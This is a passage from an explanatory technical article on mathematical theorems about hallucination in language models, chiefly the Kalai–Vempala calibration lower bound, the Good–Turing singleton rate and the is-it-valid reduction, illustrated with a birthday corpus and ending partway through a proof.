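# Theoretical limits on hallucination and factual error in language models

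## What does a theorem about hallucination assume?

A language model is a computer program that generates text. The large models behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude learn from vast collections of existing writing, and they sometimes produce plausible but false statements, such as a wrong date of birth, a court case that never took place, or a book that doesn't exist. Researchers call these hallucinations. Most work on hallucination is experimental, but since 2023 some researchers have tried to determine by mathematical proof whether a language model can avoid hallucinating entirely and, if it can't, how often it must hallucinate.

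Four published answers to whether language models must hallucinate can all be right, though they seem to contradict one another, because each makes different simplifying assumptions about truth, training and error. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves a lower bound on how often a certain kind of model states falsehoods. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that every computable model errs somewhere, for some choice of what is true. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts that result but shows that enough good training data can make errors as rare as one likes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of a paper by its researchers, rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

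### Language models and pretraining

For the purposes of a proof, a language model is a probability distribution over strings of text. Call it $g$: for any string $x$, $g(x)$ is the probability that the model produces $x$. Actual models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a distribution that depends on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text:

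$$g(t_1 \dots t_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} g(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

Any distribution over whole texts can be broken down into next-token probabilities. So Kalai and Vempala conclude that generating text word by word is not in itself a statistical cause of hallucination, though it may matter when computing power is limited.

The training text comes from a distribution too, the data distribution $p$. Pretraining means fitting $g$ to $p$, of which the developers only ever see a sample. The usual measure of fit is the cross-entropy:

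$$L(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log g(x)]$$

The loss is the average, over texts drawn from $p$, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each text. A text with a model probability of one half adds little to the total, one with a probability of a millionth adds a lot, and one with probability zero makes the loss infinite. The loss is lowest when $g = p$, and the excess over that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The formula doesn't take into account whether a text is true, so giving probability to a falsehood raises the loss only because it leaves less probability for texts that do occur.

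Pretraining produces a base model. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of the model's responses to steer its behaviour. This post-training tends to reduce hallucination, but Kalai and Vempala point out that it also tends to make the model's probabilities less reliable as measures of confidence.

### A corpus of birthdays

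*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as its standard example. A small version, enough to fix the notation, has 1,000 people, none of them famous, and 365 possible dates for each, ignoring leap days. This gives 365,000 statements of the form "this person's birthday is on that date", all equally plausible to a stranger, of which 1,000 are true and 364,000 are false. For each person there is also the response "I don't know this person's birthday", which is called an abstention because it makes no claim about the date.

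The valid set $V$ contains the true statements and the abstentions. The error set $E$ contains the 364,000 false statements. The hallucination rate is $g(E)$, the probability that the model generates a statement in $E$.

Suppose we build a corpus of 1,000 true statements, each time picking one of the people at random, with repeats allowed, and writing down the correct date. The data distribution $p$ then gives each true statement probability 1/1,000 and gives $E$ probability zero. Error-free data is an idealisation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) adopt it in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* because one would expect errors in the training text to increase hallucination, which makes a lower bound for clean data more informative.

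Some people will turn up in the corpus two or three times, and on average about 368 won't turn up at all. Let $U$ be the set of statements absent from the corpus. The missing mass $p(U)$ is the probability that the next statement drawn from $p$ is in $U$, here about 0.37. A learner can't infer the 368 missing dates from the 632 known ones, which is what makes a birthday an arbitrary fact. Whether an inequality between two numbers is true isn't arbitrary in this sense, because a learner can pick up the rule from other examples.

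### Four choices behind every theorem

**What makes a statement true.** In the birthday example, a list of dates determines which statements are true. Text in general has no such list, so each theorem needs a substitute. Kalai and Vempala define the facts as the support of $p$, meaning everything the data distribution produces with positive probability. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the same framework and acknowledge that it contains no semantic notion of truth. Under it, a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain. Kalai and colleagues relax this definition by allowing any division of the plausible strings into $V$ and $E$, as long as $p(E) = 0$.

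Xu and colleagues instead treat truth as a fixed function $f$ that assigns one correct output to every input. Any other output counts as a hallucination, including "I don't know" wherever $f$ returns something else. Suzuki and colleagues allow a set of acceptable outputs for each input, so a question without a yes-or-no answer can still have a correct reply.

A third substitute for $V$ comes from the theory of formal languages, where a language is a set of strings. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses an unknown language as $V$. The learner knows only that this language is on a list of candidates, which may be infinite. Definitions also vary outside theoretical work. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier definitions and argues that they are versions of a single definition, differing in the reference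 "world" used to check the output and in the rule for handling conflicts.

**How the training examples arrive.** The birthday corpus consists of independent random draws from $p$, and Kalai and Vempala's bounds assume the same. Under random draws, common facts show up early and often. Kleinberg and Mullainathan don't make this assumption. In their setting, an adversary, an imaginary opponent who wants the learner to fail, presents the strings of the language in any order, as long as each string eventually appears. The adversary could hold back one person's birthday for a million steps. The learner sees no false examples and gets no feedback on whether its own outputs are right.

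The languages in this game have to be infinite, because with a finite one, such as a list of a thousand birthdays, the learner would run out of new statements to produce. A theorem can also combine the formal-language setup with random examples. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) keeps the unknown formal language but draws the examples at random from a distribution whose support is that language.

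An impossibility theorem is stronger when it covers a wider class of learners. Kalai and Vempala cover any algorithm that turns a set of documents into a distribution, so their bound would still apply to a better neural network. Xu and colleagues cover every model whose outputs a program can compute in finite time. Other theorems assume limited resources, such as limited memory in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026).

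A possibility theorem only has to show that one learner succeeds, and that learner may be one nobody would want to build. The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses a "rote memorizer", which stores its training questions and answers in a table and returns an empty string for everything else. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions it has to cover. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can check whether any string belongs to any candidate language, but there is no obvious equivalent of this check for statements about the world.

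Theorems about hallucination define failure in ways that range from very strict to very lenient. Xu and colleagues say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong. They also prove a version with infinitely many wrong answers. Kalavasis and colleagues say a trained model fails if it could output even one invalid string, however unlikely. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow any number of errors, as long as they eventually stop.

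*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows errors to continue forever but limits the fraction of steps on which they occur. For example, a learner that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time, never stops making errors, but it makes only 21 in the first 1,048,576 steps, and the fraction shrinks towards zero. The paper shows that this differs from requiring errors to stop by constructing a collection of languages for which some learner achieves an error rate of zero but no learner makes only finitely many errors.

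### Existence, rate and the worst case

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from reading "some error occurs" as "errors are common". The first claim can be nearly trivial. Kalai and Vempala note that language models commonly give every string a positive probability, and any such model hallucinates with positive probability. This would be true in the birthday example whether $g(E)$ were 0.37 or one in a trillion, but a user would want to know the rate.

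Infinitely many errors don't imply a high error rate either. In an example in the spirit of Suzuki and colleagues, all possible questions are numbered, and users ask the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that answers the first twenty correctly and all the rest incorrectly makes infinitely many errors, but a user will see one only about once in a million questions. Whether that rate is negligible depends on the application, as Suzuki and colleagues concede. Their guarantee also doesn't establish how rare errors are for a corpus of realistic size.

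Theorems also differ in how they treat the world the model has to describe. For any fixed list of 1,000 birthdays, a model with that list built in gets every date right, so a theorem that all models make errors on birthdays has to let the list vary. A worst-case theorem does this by fixing the learner first and then choosing facts that the learner gets wrong. If the model gives 3 March as someone's birthday, for example, the true date is set to 4 March. Xu and colleagues do this systematically, constructing a function $f$ that differs from each model in a given list on at least one input.

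An average-case theorem draws the truth at random, without regard to the learner. The guess of 3 March is then wrong with probability 364/365. Kalai and Vempala's bound is average-case and holds with high probability over randomly drawn worlds and corpora. Unlike most worst-case theorems, it gives a number, but that number is only as reliable as the assumptions about which worlds are likely. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, states that a worst-case theorem of this kind does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate. Worst-case assumptions make positive results stronger, because a learner that succeeds when an adversary orders the examples also succeeds with any easier order.

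### Two models that never err

No theorem can show that every language model has a positive hallucination rate, because some models never err. A model that only repeats random lines of the birthday corpus has $g(E) = 0$, since every line is true. A model that always responds "I don't know this person's birthday" also has $g(E) = 0$. Kalai and colleagues mention both as the reason why proving that base models err takes some work. An impossibility result must therefore require something of the model besides the absence of error, and there are several possible requirements.

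One assumption is novelty. Kleinberg and Mullainathan require strings that have not yet appeared among the examples, which rules out a model that only repeats those examples. This requirement is mild by itself, and they prove that a learner can meet it for every countable list of candidate languages. It is much harsher in Das and Srivastava's setting, where a model cannot tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. There, a model is safe from error only if $g(U) = 0$, meaning that it never produces anything outside its training data.

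Kalavasis and colleagues add breadth, the requirement that the model be able to produce all the valid strings it hasn't seen. Their example of a model without breadth is one that only outputs "I am a language model". In the birthday example, breadth would mean that the model could state each of the 368 missing dates while giving no probability to any of the 133,952 wrong dates for the same people.

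A theorem can also assume that the model must answer, as Xu and colleagues do for every input. Imamura allows the model to abstain, but a model that always abstains trivially avoids error, so the question becomes how large a set of questions a model can guarantee to answer definitely and correctly.

The remaining requirement is that the model fit the data distribution, which comes closest to what pretraining optimizes. Both trivial models fail it with infinite cross-entropy, because they give probability zero to the true birthdays of the 368 missing people and $p$ does not. A model that has all 1,000 names can instead give probability 1/1,000 to each of the 632 birthdays in its training data and, for each missing person, spread 1/1,000 evenly over all 365 dates. Its cross-entropy is about 9.1 (in natural logarithms), not far above the best possible value, the 6.9 of $p$. Its hallucination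 rate is 0.37.

A perfect copy of $p$ would fit better still and never err, but a learner cannot obtain one from a corpus that leaves out 368 of the dates. Kalai and Vempala assume only calibration, not a good fit. Roughly, a model is calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives a certain probability, the average frequency in the data matches that probability. The hedging model is perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is below the missing mass by only one part in 365.

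## Why must a calibrated model invent facts missing from its training data?

Kalai and Vempala prove that no calibrated learner can get a hallucination rate much below the hedging model's 0.37 on the birthday corpus, as long as the facts are arbitrary in a precise sense. They also show how to estimate this rate from the training data alone, by counting the facts that appear there exactly once.

### Facts that appear once

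The missing mass $p(U)$ concerns statements nobody has seen, so it looks impossible to measure from the corpus. The statistician I. J. Good published a way round this in 1953, in a paper on the frequencies of species, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Take one example out of the corpus and ask whether it would be new to someone who had read all the others. It would be new exactly when its fact appears nowhere else. The share of examples that pass this test therefore estimates how often a fresh example will be new. This share is the singleton rate, and statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass:

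$$\hat M = \frac{\text{number of facts that appear exactly once}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples. In the birthday corpus, about 368 of the 1,000 lines mention a person who appears in no other line, and about 368 people are missing from the corpus. For any distribution, the average singleton rate is at least the average missing mass and exceeds it by at most $1/n$.

In any one corpus, chance can push the two apart. Kalai and Vempala use a guarantee due to David McAllester and Luis Ortiz, which holds for every distribution $p$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

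$$|p(U) - \hat M| \le \frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

With a million examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the right-hand side is about 0.006. With a thousand examples it is 0.19, so the guarantee is not much use unless the corpus is large.

### How little the corpus reveals

The singleton rate estimates how often new facts come up, but a model must get them wrong only if the corpus gives very little evidence about which unseen statements are true. Kalai and Vempala formalize this condition by treating the world itself as random. They draw a data distribution $p$ at random from a range of possible ones, then draw $n$ examples from $p$. The learner sees only these examples, which are all true and contain at most one fact each.

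**Sparse facts.** True statements ($V$) are much rarer than plausible false ones ($E$), with $|V| \le e^{-s}|E|$ for some number $s$. For birthdays, the ratio $e^{-s}$ is 1/364. Kalai and Vempala have in mind far sparser facts, such as who ate which lunch, where, when and why, because almost every combination of a person, a sandwich, a restaurant and a date is false.

**Regular facts.** Given the corpus, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

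**Regular probabilities** means that, given the corpus, every unseen statement has the same expected frequency under $p$. With regular facts alone, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but some can still be far more common than the rest if they are true.

A simple random construction produces a world that meets both regularity conditions. The true statements are drawn at random from all the plausible ones and put in random order, and the statement at position $i$ has a frequency proportional to $1/i^k$ for some constant $k$. A few facts are then very common and most are rare, as in ordinary text, but a statement's content gives no information about its truth or frequency.

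Birthdays break the regularity conditions slightly. If the training data says a person was born on 3 March, the other 364 dates must be false for that person, whereas each date for a person missing from the data still has a 1/365 chance of being right. Kalai and Vempala allow for such cases with a constant $r$. No unseen statement may be more than $r$ times as likely to be true as the average unseen statement, and its expected frequency may not be more than $r$ times the average for unseen statements. In the corpus of 1,000 lines, $r$ is about 2.7.

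### Calibration as a blurred copy

The theorem also needs an exact definition of calibration. Divide all the statements into bins, and within each bin share out $p$'s total probability evenly. This gives a coarsened version of the data distribution:

$$p^{\Pi}(x) = \frac{p(B)}{|B|} \quad \text{for every statement } x \text{ in bin } B$$

where $\Pi$ is the division into bins. A model is calibrated if $g = p^{\Pi}$ for some division. A perfect copy of $p$ qualifies, with one statement per bin. So does a model that gives every plausible statement the same probability, with everything in a single bin. Calibration is therefore a modest requirement, which a very ignorant model can meet.

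To measure how far a model is from calibration, Kalai and Vempala sort statements into bins according to the probability that $g$ gives them, and compare $g$ with $p$ coarsened over those bins:

$$\mathrm{Mis}(g,p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x}\left|p^{\Pi}(x) - g(x)\right|$$

This number, the miscalibration, lies between 0 and 1. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of statements. It is 0 for the hedging model and 0.37 for the model that repeats random lines of the corpus, because the repeating model puts all its probability on the 632 known birthdays, where $p$ puts only 0.63. The repeating model never makes an error, but it assigns too much probability to the known facts, and the excess is exactly the missing mass.

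The bins contain statements rather than words. Trigram models, an older type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated word by word, yet they mostly produce gibberish. Kalai and Vempala therefore argue that calibration has to concern the information in a text. But a real model can phrase one fact in an enormous number of ways, so they concede that computing its miscalibration may be intractable.

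The theorem assumes calibration rather than low training loss, which is what developers minimize, because a fairly low loss is compatible with almost no hallucination. To show this, Kalai and Vempala take any model that hallucinates and alter it so that 99% of the time it outputs the single word "yay" and otherwise behaves as before. The hallucination rate drops below 1%, while the loss rises by at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is small next to the information in a long document. The altered model is badly miscalibrated because the data hardly ever contain a document consisting of "yay". The theorem applies to actual base models only if they are close to calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues cite both theoretical and experimental support that they are.

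### The lower bound

Suppose facts are sparse and both regularity conditions hold. Then for any learning algorithm, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of world and corpus,

$$g(E) \;\ge\; \hat M \;-\; \mathrm{Mis}(g,p) \;-\; \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

For a corpus of a million examples with a singleton rate of 0.2, a million falsehoods for every fact, and $\delta = 0.01$, the sparsity term is $3 \times 10^{-6}/0.01 = 0.0003$ and the sampling term is 0.0062. The hallucination rate is then at least 0.193 minus the miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model states a falsehood at least 19% of the time, and a model that errs only 5% of the time must have a miscalibration of at least 0.14.

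The proof starts with a fixed corpus and works backward to all the worlds that could have produced it. The model depends only on the corpus, so it is fixed too, but the truth of the unseen statements is still open.

The next step is to show that the model gives a lot of probability to unseen statements. By the definition of miscalibration, $g(U) \ge p^{\Pi}(U) - \mathrm{Mis}(g,p)$. The coarsened probability $p^{\Pi}(U)$ can be smaller than $p(U)$, because averaging within a bin can move probability from unseen statements to seen ones. Each seen statement gains at most the average probability of the unseen statements in its bin. If $O$ is the set of seen statements, the expected loss of probability is therefore at most $|O|$ times the largest expected probability of any unseen statement.

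Some of the probability $g(U)$ may land on unseen truths. On average, over the worlds compatible with the corpus, this amount is

$$\mathbb{E}[g(V \cap U)] = \sum_{x \in U} g(x)\Pr[x \in V] \;\le\; \max_{x \in U}\Pr[x \in V]$$

The model can spread its probability over the unseen statements however it likes. Under regular facts this makes no difference, because each has the same small chance of being true. Whatever doesn't land on a truth lands on a falsehood, which gives

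$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p(U) - \mathrm{Mis}(g,p) - g(E)\big)_+\Big] \;\le\; \max_{x \in U}\Pr[x \in V] \;+\; |O|\max_{x \in U}\mathbb{E}[p(x)]$$

The subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero, so the left-hand side is the average amount by which the hallucination rate falls short of the missing mass minus the miscalibration. When both regularity conditions hold, each term on the right is at most $e^{-s}$. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, turns this bound on the average into one that holds with high probability and produces the term $3e^{-s}/\delta$. Replacing $p(U)$ with the singleton rate adds the square-root term.

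For the birthday corpus, the right-hand side of the last inequality is $1/365 + 632/365{,}000$, or about 0.0045. So the average hallucination rate of any calibrated model is at most half a percentage point below 0.37. The final formula is much cruder. With 364 falsehoods per truth and $\delta = 0.01$, the term $3e^{-s}/\delta$ is 0.82, even ignoring the slight irregularity of birthdays, which makes the lower bound negative. At that confidence level, falsehoods must outnumber facts by 30,000 to 1 before the term drops to 0.01.

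Kalai and Vempala also show that no general lower bound could be much higher. They describe a learner that spreads a total probability of $\hat M$ evenly over all unseen statements and the remaining $1 - \hat M$ evenly over the seen ones. Its hallucination rate never exceeds $\hat M$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ its miscalibration is at most $3\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/n}$, or 0.007 for the corpus of a million. The learner would be useless as a language model because it ignores how often each known fact occurs, but it is enough for the proof.

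### Facts that escape the bound

The strength of the bound depends heavily on the regularity conditions. If the world has regular facts but not regular probabilities, one unseen statement could account for a large share of $p$, and a calibrated model could mask that share by putting the statement in a bin full of seen ones. Kalai and Vempala can then prove only a weaker bound, in which the sparsity term becomes $3ne^{-s}/\delta$. In the example with a million training examples, the term rises from 0.0003 to 300, which makes the lower bound on the hallucination rate negative and therefore uninformative. Reducing the term to 0.01 would require about 30 billion falsehoods for every fact.

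When the regularity conditions do hold, the bound applies separately to each kind of fact, with that kind's own singleton rate and miscalibration. If half the posts about people's lunches appear once in the corpus, a calibrated model should invent about half of its statements about lunches. But few references to books and articles older than a day or so should be singletons, because even a paper nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on university web pages and in several publication indexes. The theorem therefore gives no reason for a model to invent references, although this was one of the most notorious forms of hallucination when Kalai and Vempala wrote. They suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause. If so, better architectures or training methods, or a database of facts that the model consults as it writes, might fix invented references without further training.

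Kalai and Vempala give two reasons to expect many facts to appear only once, even in a corpus the size of the web. First, developers remove duplicates from their training text, which leaves some repeated facts with a single appearance. Second, in many collections with a few very common items and a long tail of rare ones, the share of items that appear once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Minutes of public meetings, for instance, contain many unremarkable facts that nobody repeats.

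The theorem also excludes systematic facts, those that follow from a rule, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong. Many real facts are partly systematic. If a person eats the same lunch in the same place most days, some unseen statements about that person are much more likely than others, so $r$ is large and the bound weakens, as it should, because a model could learn the habit and guess well. Real documents also contain many facts, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this could make the minimum hallucination rate lower than in their model.

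### Giving up calibration

Das and Srivastava, who presented their paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, show that abandoning calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. The model that repeats its corpus is miscalibrated and does avoid hallucination, but it does so by producing nothing new. They say that a model innovates if $g(U) > 0$, meaning that it gives some probability to statements absent from the corpus.

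One direction is immediate. Every statement in the corpus is true, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. For the converse, Das and Srivastava assume regular facts and at most $K$ true statements. They don't assume calibration or regular probabilities. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Suppose the model innovates, and pick an unseen statement $x^*$ with $g(x^*) > 0$.
2. By regular facts, every unseen statement has the same probability $q$ of being true, so the expected number of unseen truths is $q|U|$.
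3. There are at most $K$ truths in total, so $q|U| \le K$ and $q \le K/|U|$.
4. Hence $x^*$ is false with probability at least $1 - K/|U|$, and whenever it is false, $g(E) \ge g(x^*) > 0$.

If a million of a trillion plausible statements are facts, a model that innovates at all has a hallucination rate above zero with probability at least 0.999999. This result doesn't establish how far above zero the rate is.

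Das and Srivastava go on to bound the rate. On average, at most a fraction $K/|U|$ of the probability that the model gives to unseen statements falls on true ones. Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$g(E) \ge g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\delta|U|}\right)$$

When facts are very sparse, nearly everything new that the model produces is false. A model can therefore reduce its hallucination rate by moving probability from unseen statements to seen ones. This kind of miscalibration helps because it lowers $g(U)$. Other kinds, such as exaggerating the differences between common facts and slightly less common ones, leave $g(U)$ and the bound unchanged.

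Their other rate bound replaces the factor in brackets with $1/(K+1)$ and holds with the higher probability $1 - K/|U|$. The argument has two cases. If the model gives no unseen statement more than $g(U)/(K+1)$, the $K$ truths together get at most $Kg(U)/(K+1)$, which leaves at least $g(U)/(K+1)$ for falsehoods. If some unseen statement gets more, it is almost certainly false.

The factor $1/(K+1)$ is tiny when there are many facts. It reappears when Das and Srivastava connect innovation to missing mass, because a bin may contain one unseen statement and up to $K$ seen ones. Averaging may then leave the unseen statement with only $1/(K+1)$ of the bin's probability. The table compares the bounds for a perfectly calibrated model in a world with a million facts, a trillion plausible statements and a million training examples, where the singleton rate, missing mass and $g(U)$ are each 0.2.

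| Source | Conditions besides sparse facts | Bound uses | Failure probability | Hallucination rate at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | regular facts, regular probabilities | singleton rate | 0.01 | 0.193 |
| Kalai and Vempala | regular facts | singleton rate | 0.01 | about −300 |
| Das and Srivastava | regular facts | $g(U)$ | 0.01 | 0.19998 |
| Das and Srivastava | regular facts | $g(U)$ | 0.000001 | 0.0000002 |
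| Das and Srivastava | regular facts | missing mass | 0.01 | 0.0000002 |

Das and Srivastava present the last bound as qualitatively recovering Kalai and Vempala's conclusion under weaker assumptions, and it does stay positive where the older bound does not. But it allows a rate as low as one falsehood in five million statements, and a miscalibration of 0.0000002 would reduce the bound to zero. The bound in terms of $g(U)$ with failure probability 0.01 is the useful one. A developer with access to the training data can estimate $g(U)$ directly by generating statements and checking how many are absent from the corpus.

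### Experiments on small models

Testing the theorem requires knowing every true statement and how often each occurs, which is impossible for a model trained on the web. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built small datasets in which they controlled both. They took facts about films from the IMDb database, each a list of an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They gave the facts different frequencies, drew 10,000 training examples, and trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They then generated 10,000 lists from each model and counted any list that was not among the true ones as a hallucination.

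Miao and Kearns moved the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by varying how unequal the fact frequencies were. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows the hallucination rate to be lower than the singleton rate because it subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns say they use the inequality as a guide and don't check it strictly. Their design also doesn't isolate the effect of singletons, because a corpus dominated by a few facts has both fewer singletons and fewer distinct facts for a bigram model to mix up.

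They then varied miscalibration while holding the singleton rate fixed. After training a bigram model, they counted some of the training examples a second time, which made the model overconfident about those facts. Counting about 6% of the examples twice raised miscalibration sharply. The technique cut hallucination by up to half, with the largest reductions where singletons were common. When they counted every example twice, miscalibration and hallucination returned to their starting values, because doubling all the counts leaves the proportions unchanged.

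The first version of the paper also tested Google's Gemini model by putting more than 1,000 invented statements into its prompt and asking for new ones. Hallucination increased as the singleton rate rose from 10% to 90%. When the researchers drew the repetition counts from a bell curve instead, the singleton rate varied only between 70% and 90%, and they found no relationship between it and hallucination. The version published in February 2026 replaces this test with experiments on language models fine-tuned on short biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the biographies reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations.

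Miao and Kearns conclude that developers shouldn't routinely remove duplicates from training data. But repeating some facts doesn't teach a model the ones that are missing. A model that generates text without a prompt can lower its hallucination rate by producing facts from its training data more often, but that doesn't help when a user asks about a person the data doesn't cover.

Miao and Kearns also propose a way to estimate miscalibration when $p$ is unknown, by comparing the model's probability for each bin with the share of training examples in that bin. This fails for a model that repeats random lines of its corpus. The probabilities match the shares exactly, so the estimated miscalibration is zero. The bound then predicts that the model hallucinates at about the singleton rate, when in fact it never hallucinates. Using examples that the model hasn't trained on would avoid the problem.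 Their experiments don't depend on the estimate, since they knew $p$ and computed miscalibration exactly.

Das and Srivastava repeated the n-gram experiment with 10,000 invented biographies, each a list of seven items such as a name, a birthplace and an employer. Every new list their models generated was false, so the innovation rate and the hallucination rate were identical. They had expected this, because the items in a list have no connection that a model could learn. Models that predicted each item from the previous three or more rarely produced new lists, so they rarely hallucinated.

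Das and Srivastava also wanted a test in which new statements could be acceptable. They trained n-gram models, which predicted each word from the previous one to six words, on 2,350 customer reviews of up to 20 words each. They counted a generated text as an innovation if it was absent from the training data, and as a hallucination if a judge decided that it couldn't be a review. The judges were a human, who labelled about 900 texts, and four large language models. For all five judges, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate. But a "hallucination" here is a text that doesn't read like a review, which has little to do with false claims. Large language models can easily write new reviews that would pass this test, so the close match probably reflects how bad n-gram models are at writing. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern models.

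### When some guesses are better than others

If facts are regular, new statements are almost never true. In the proof, the expected probability a model gives to unseen truths is at most $e^{-s}$, or one in a million in the running example. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this makes discovery practically impossible for any learner. Scientists do better because what they already know makes some conjectures more plausible than others.

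They therefore extend Kalai and Vempala's model with a frontier, a set of unseen statements that each have a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true given the corpus. The other unseen statements still satisfy the regularity conditions. Within the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. If every statement on the frontier has an even chance of being true, the expected ratio is one hallucination for every discovery.

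The singleton rate now limits discoveries as well. If no bin mixes frontier statements with seen ones, the expected probability that the model gives to discoveries is at most

$$\beta\left(\hat M + \mathrm{Mis}(g,p) + \sqrt{\frac{3\ln(3/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the discovery rate, which shrinks to zero as the model moves its guesses away from the frontier. For a calibrated model with a singleton rate of 0.2, a large corpus, even odds on the frontier and no guesses outside it, the discovery and hallucination rates are both about 0.1. Full regularity would force a hallucination rate twice as high.

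They tested the prediction on two families of openly available language models. The tasks were to generate chemical formulas for materials with specified properties and to propose changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. An output counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a known answer from a test set that postdated the models' training data. They controlled the singleton rate of each training set, and models trained on more singletons consistently made more discoveries. The relationship weakened when repeated training on the same data made the models less calibrated. In these domains, removing singletons to prevent hallucinations would also have prevented some correct guesses.

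## Why is generating valid text at least as hard as recognising it?

Kalai and Vempala's bound applies only to facts that follow no pattern and that the model states without being asked a question. Kalai and colleagues obtain a more general bound by comparing the task of generating valid statements with the task of telling valid statements from errors. They turn the language model into a classifier and prove that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. If the available data don't allow anyone to classify the statements well, no calibrated model can avoid hallucinating. The inequality also covers mistakes in grammar and counting.

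### The is-it-valid test

Toss a coin. On heads, draw a statement from the data distribution $p$, which contains no errors. On tails, pick one of the statements in $E$, all with equal probability. The classifier gets the statement and has to label it valid or erroneous. Statements therefore turn up in the test with probability

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} p(x)/2 & \text{if } x \in V \\ 1/(2|E|) & \text{if } x \in E \end{cases}$$

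The misclassification rate $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the probability of a wrong label. Random guessing gives 1/2.

To use a language model as the classifier, accept $x$ if $g(x) > 1/|E|$ and reject it otherwise. A uniformly random error is any particular member of $E$ with probability $1/|E|$, so this rule accepts the statements that the model produces more often than a source of random errors would. Let $A$ be the set of accepted statements. For every error-free $p$ and every model $g$,

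$$g(E) \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \gamma, \qquad \gamma = |g(A) - p(A)|$$

The calibration gap $\gamma$ compares how often the model generates statements in $A$ with how often they occur in the data.

In the birthday corpus, the threshold is 1/364,000. The hedging model assigns each known birthday a probability well above that, and each date for a missing person a probability just below it, 1/365,000. The classifier therefore accepts the 632 known birthdays and rejects everything else, including the true birthdays of the 368 missing people. Those birthdays make up 0.368 of $p$ and half that share of the test, so the misclassification rate is 0.184. The table gives the result for this model and four others, counting 1,000 true dates and 1,000 abstentions as valid.

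| Model | Misclassification rate | $\gamma$ | Lower bound | Actual hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges on missing people | 0.184 | 0 | 0.363 | 0.367 |
| Repeats lines of the corpus | 0.184 | 0.368 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Always abstains | 0.5 | 1 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Perfect copy of $p$ | 0 | 0 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Gives every plausible statement the same probability | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9945 | 0.9945 |

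The bound is nearly exact for the two models that hallucinate.

Horokh and Rizzo (2026) make a similar check in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT. They give a gap of zero for a model that outputs random training data, but this assumes that the training data contain every valid statement, and the birthday corpus does not.

### The proof

Let $B$ be the set of rejected statements. The classifier is wrong when it accepts an error or rejects a valid statement, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} = D(A \cap E) + D(B \cap V)$. The proof relates each term to the model's own probabilities.

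1. An accepted error takes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. The model gives it more than $1/|E|$, or it would be in $B$. Adding up all the accepted errors gives $g(A \cap E) \ge 2D(A \cap E)$.
2. The test contains valid statements at half their frequency in $p$, and $p$ contains nothing else. So $2D(B \cap V) = p(B)$.
3. Every statement is in either $A$ or $B$, so the gap between $g$ and $p$ is the same on both sets. Hence $g(B) \ge p(B) - \gamma$.
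4. At most $|V|$ of the statements in $B$ are valid, and the model gives each of them at most $1/|E|$. So $g(B \cap V) \le |V|/|E|$.
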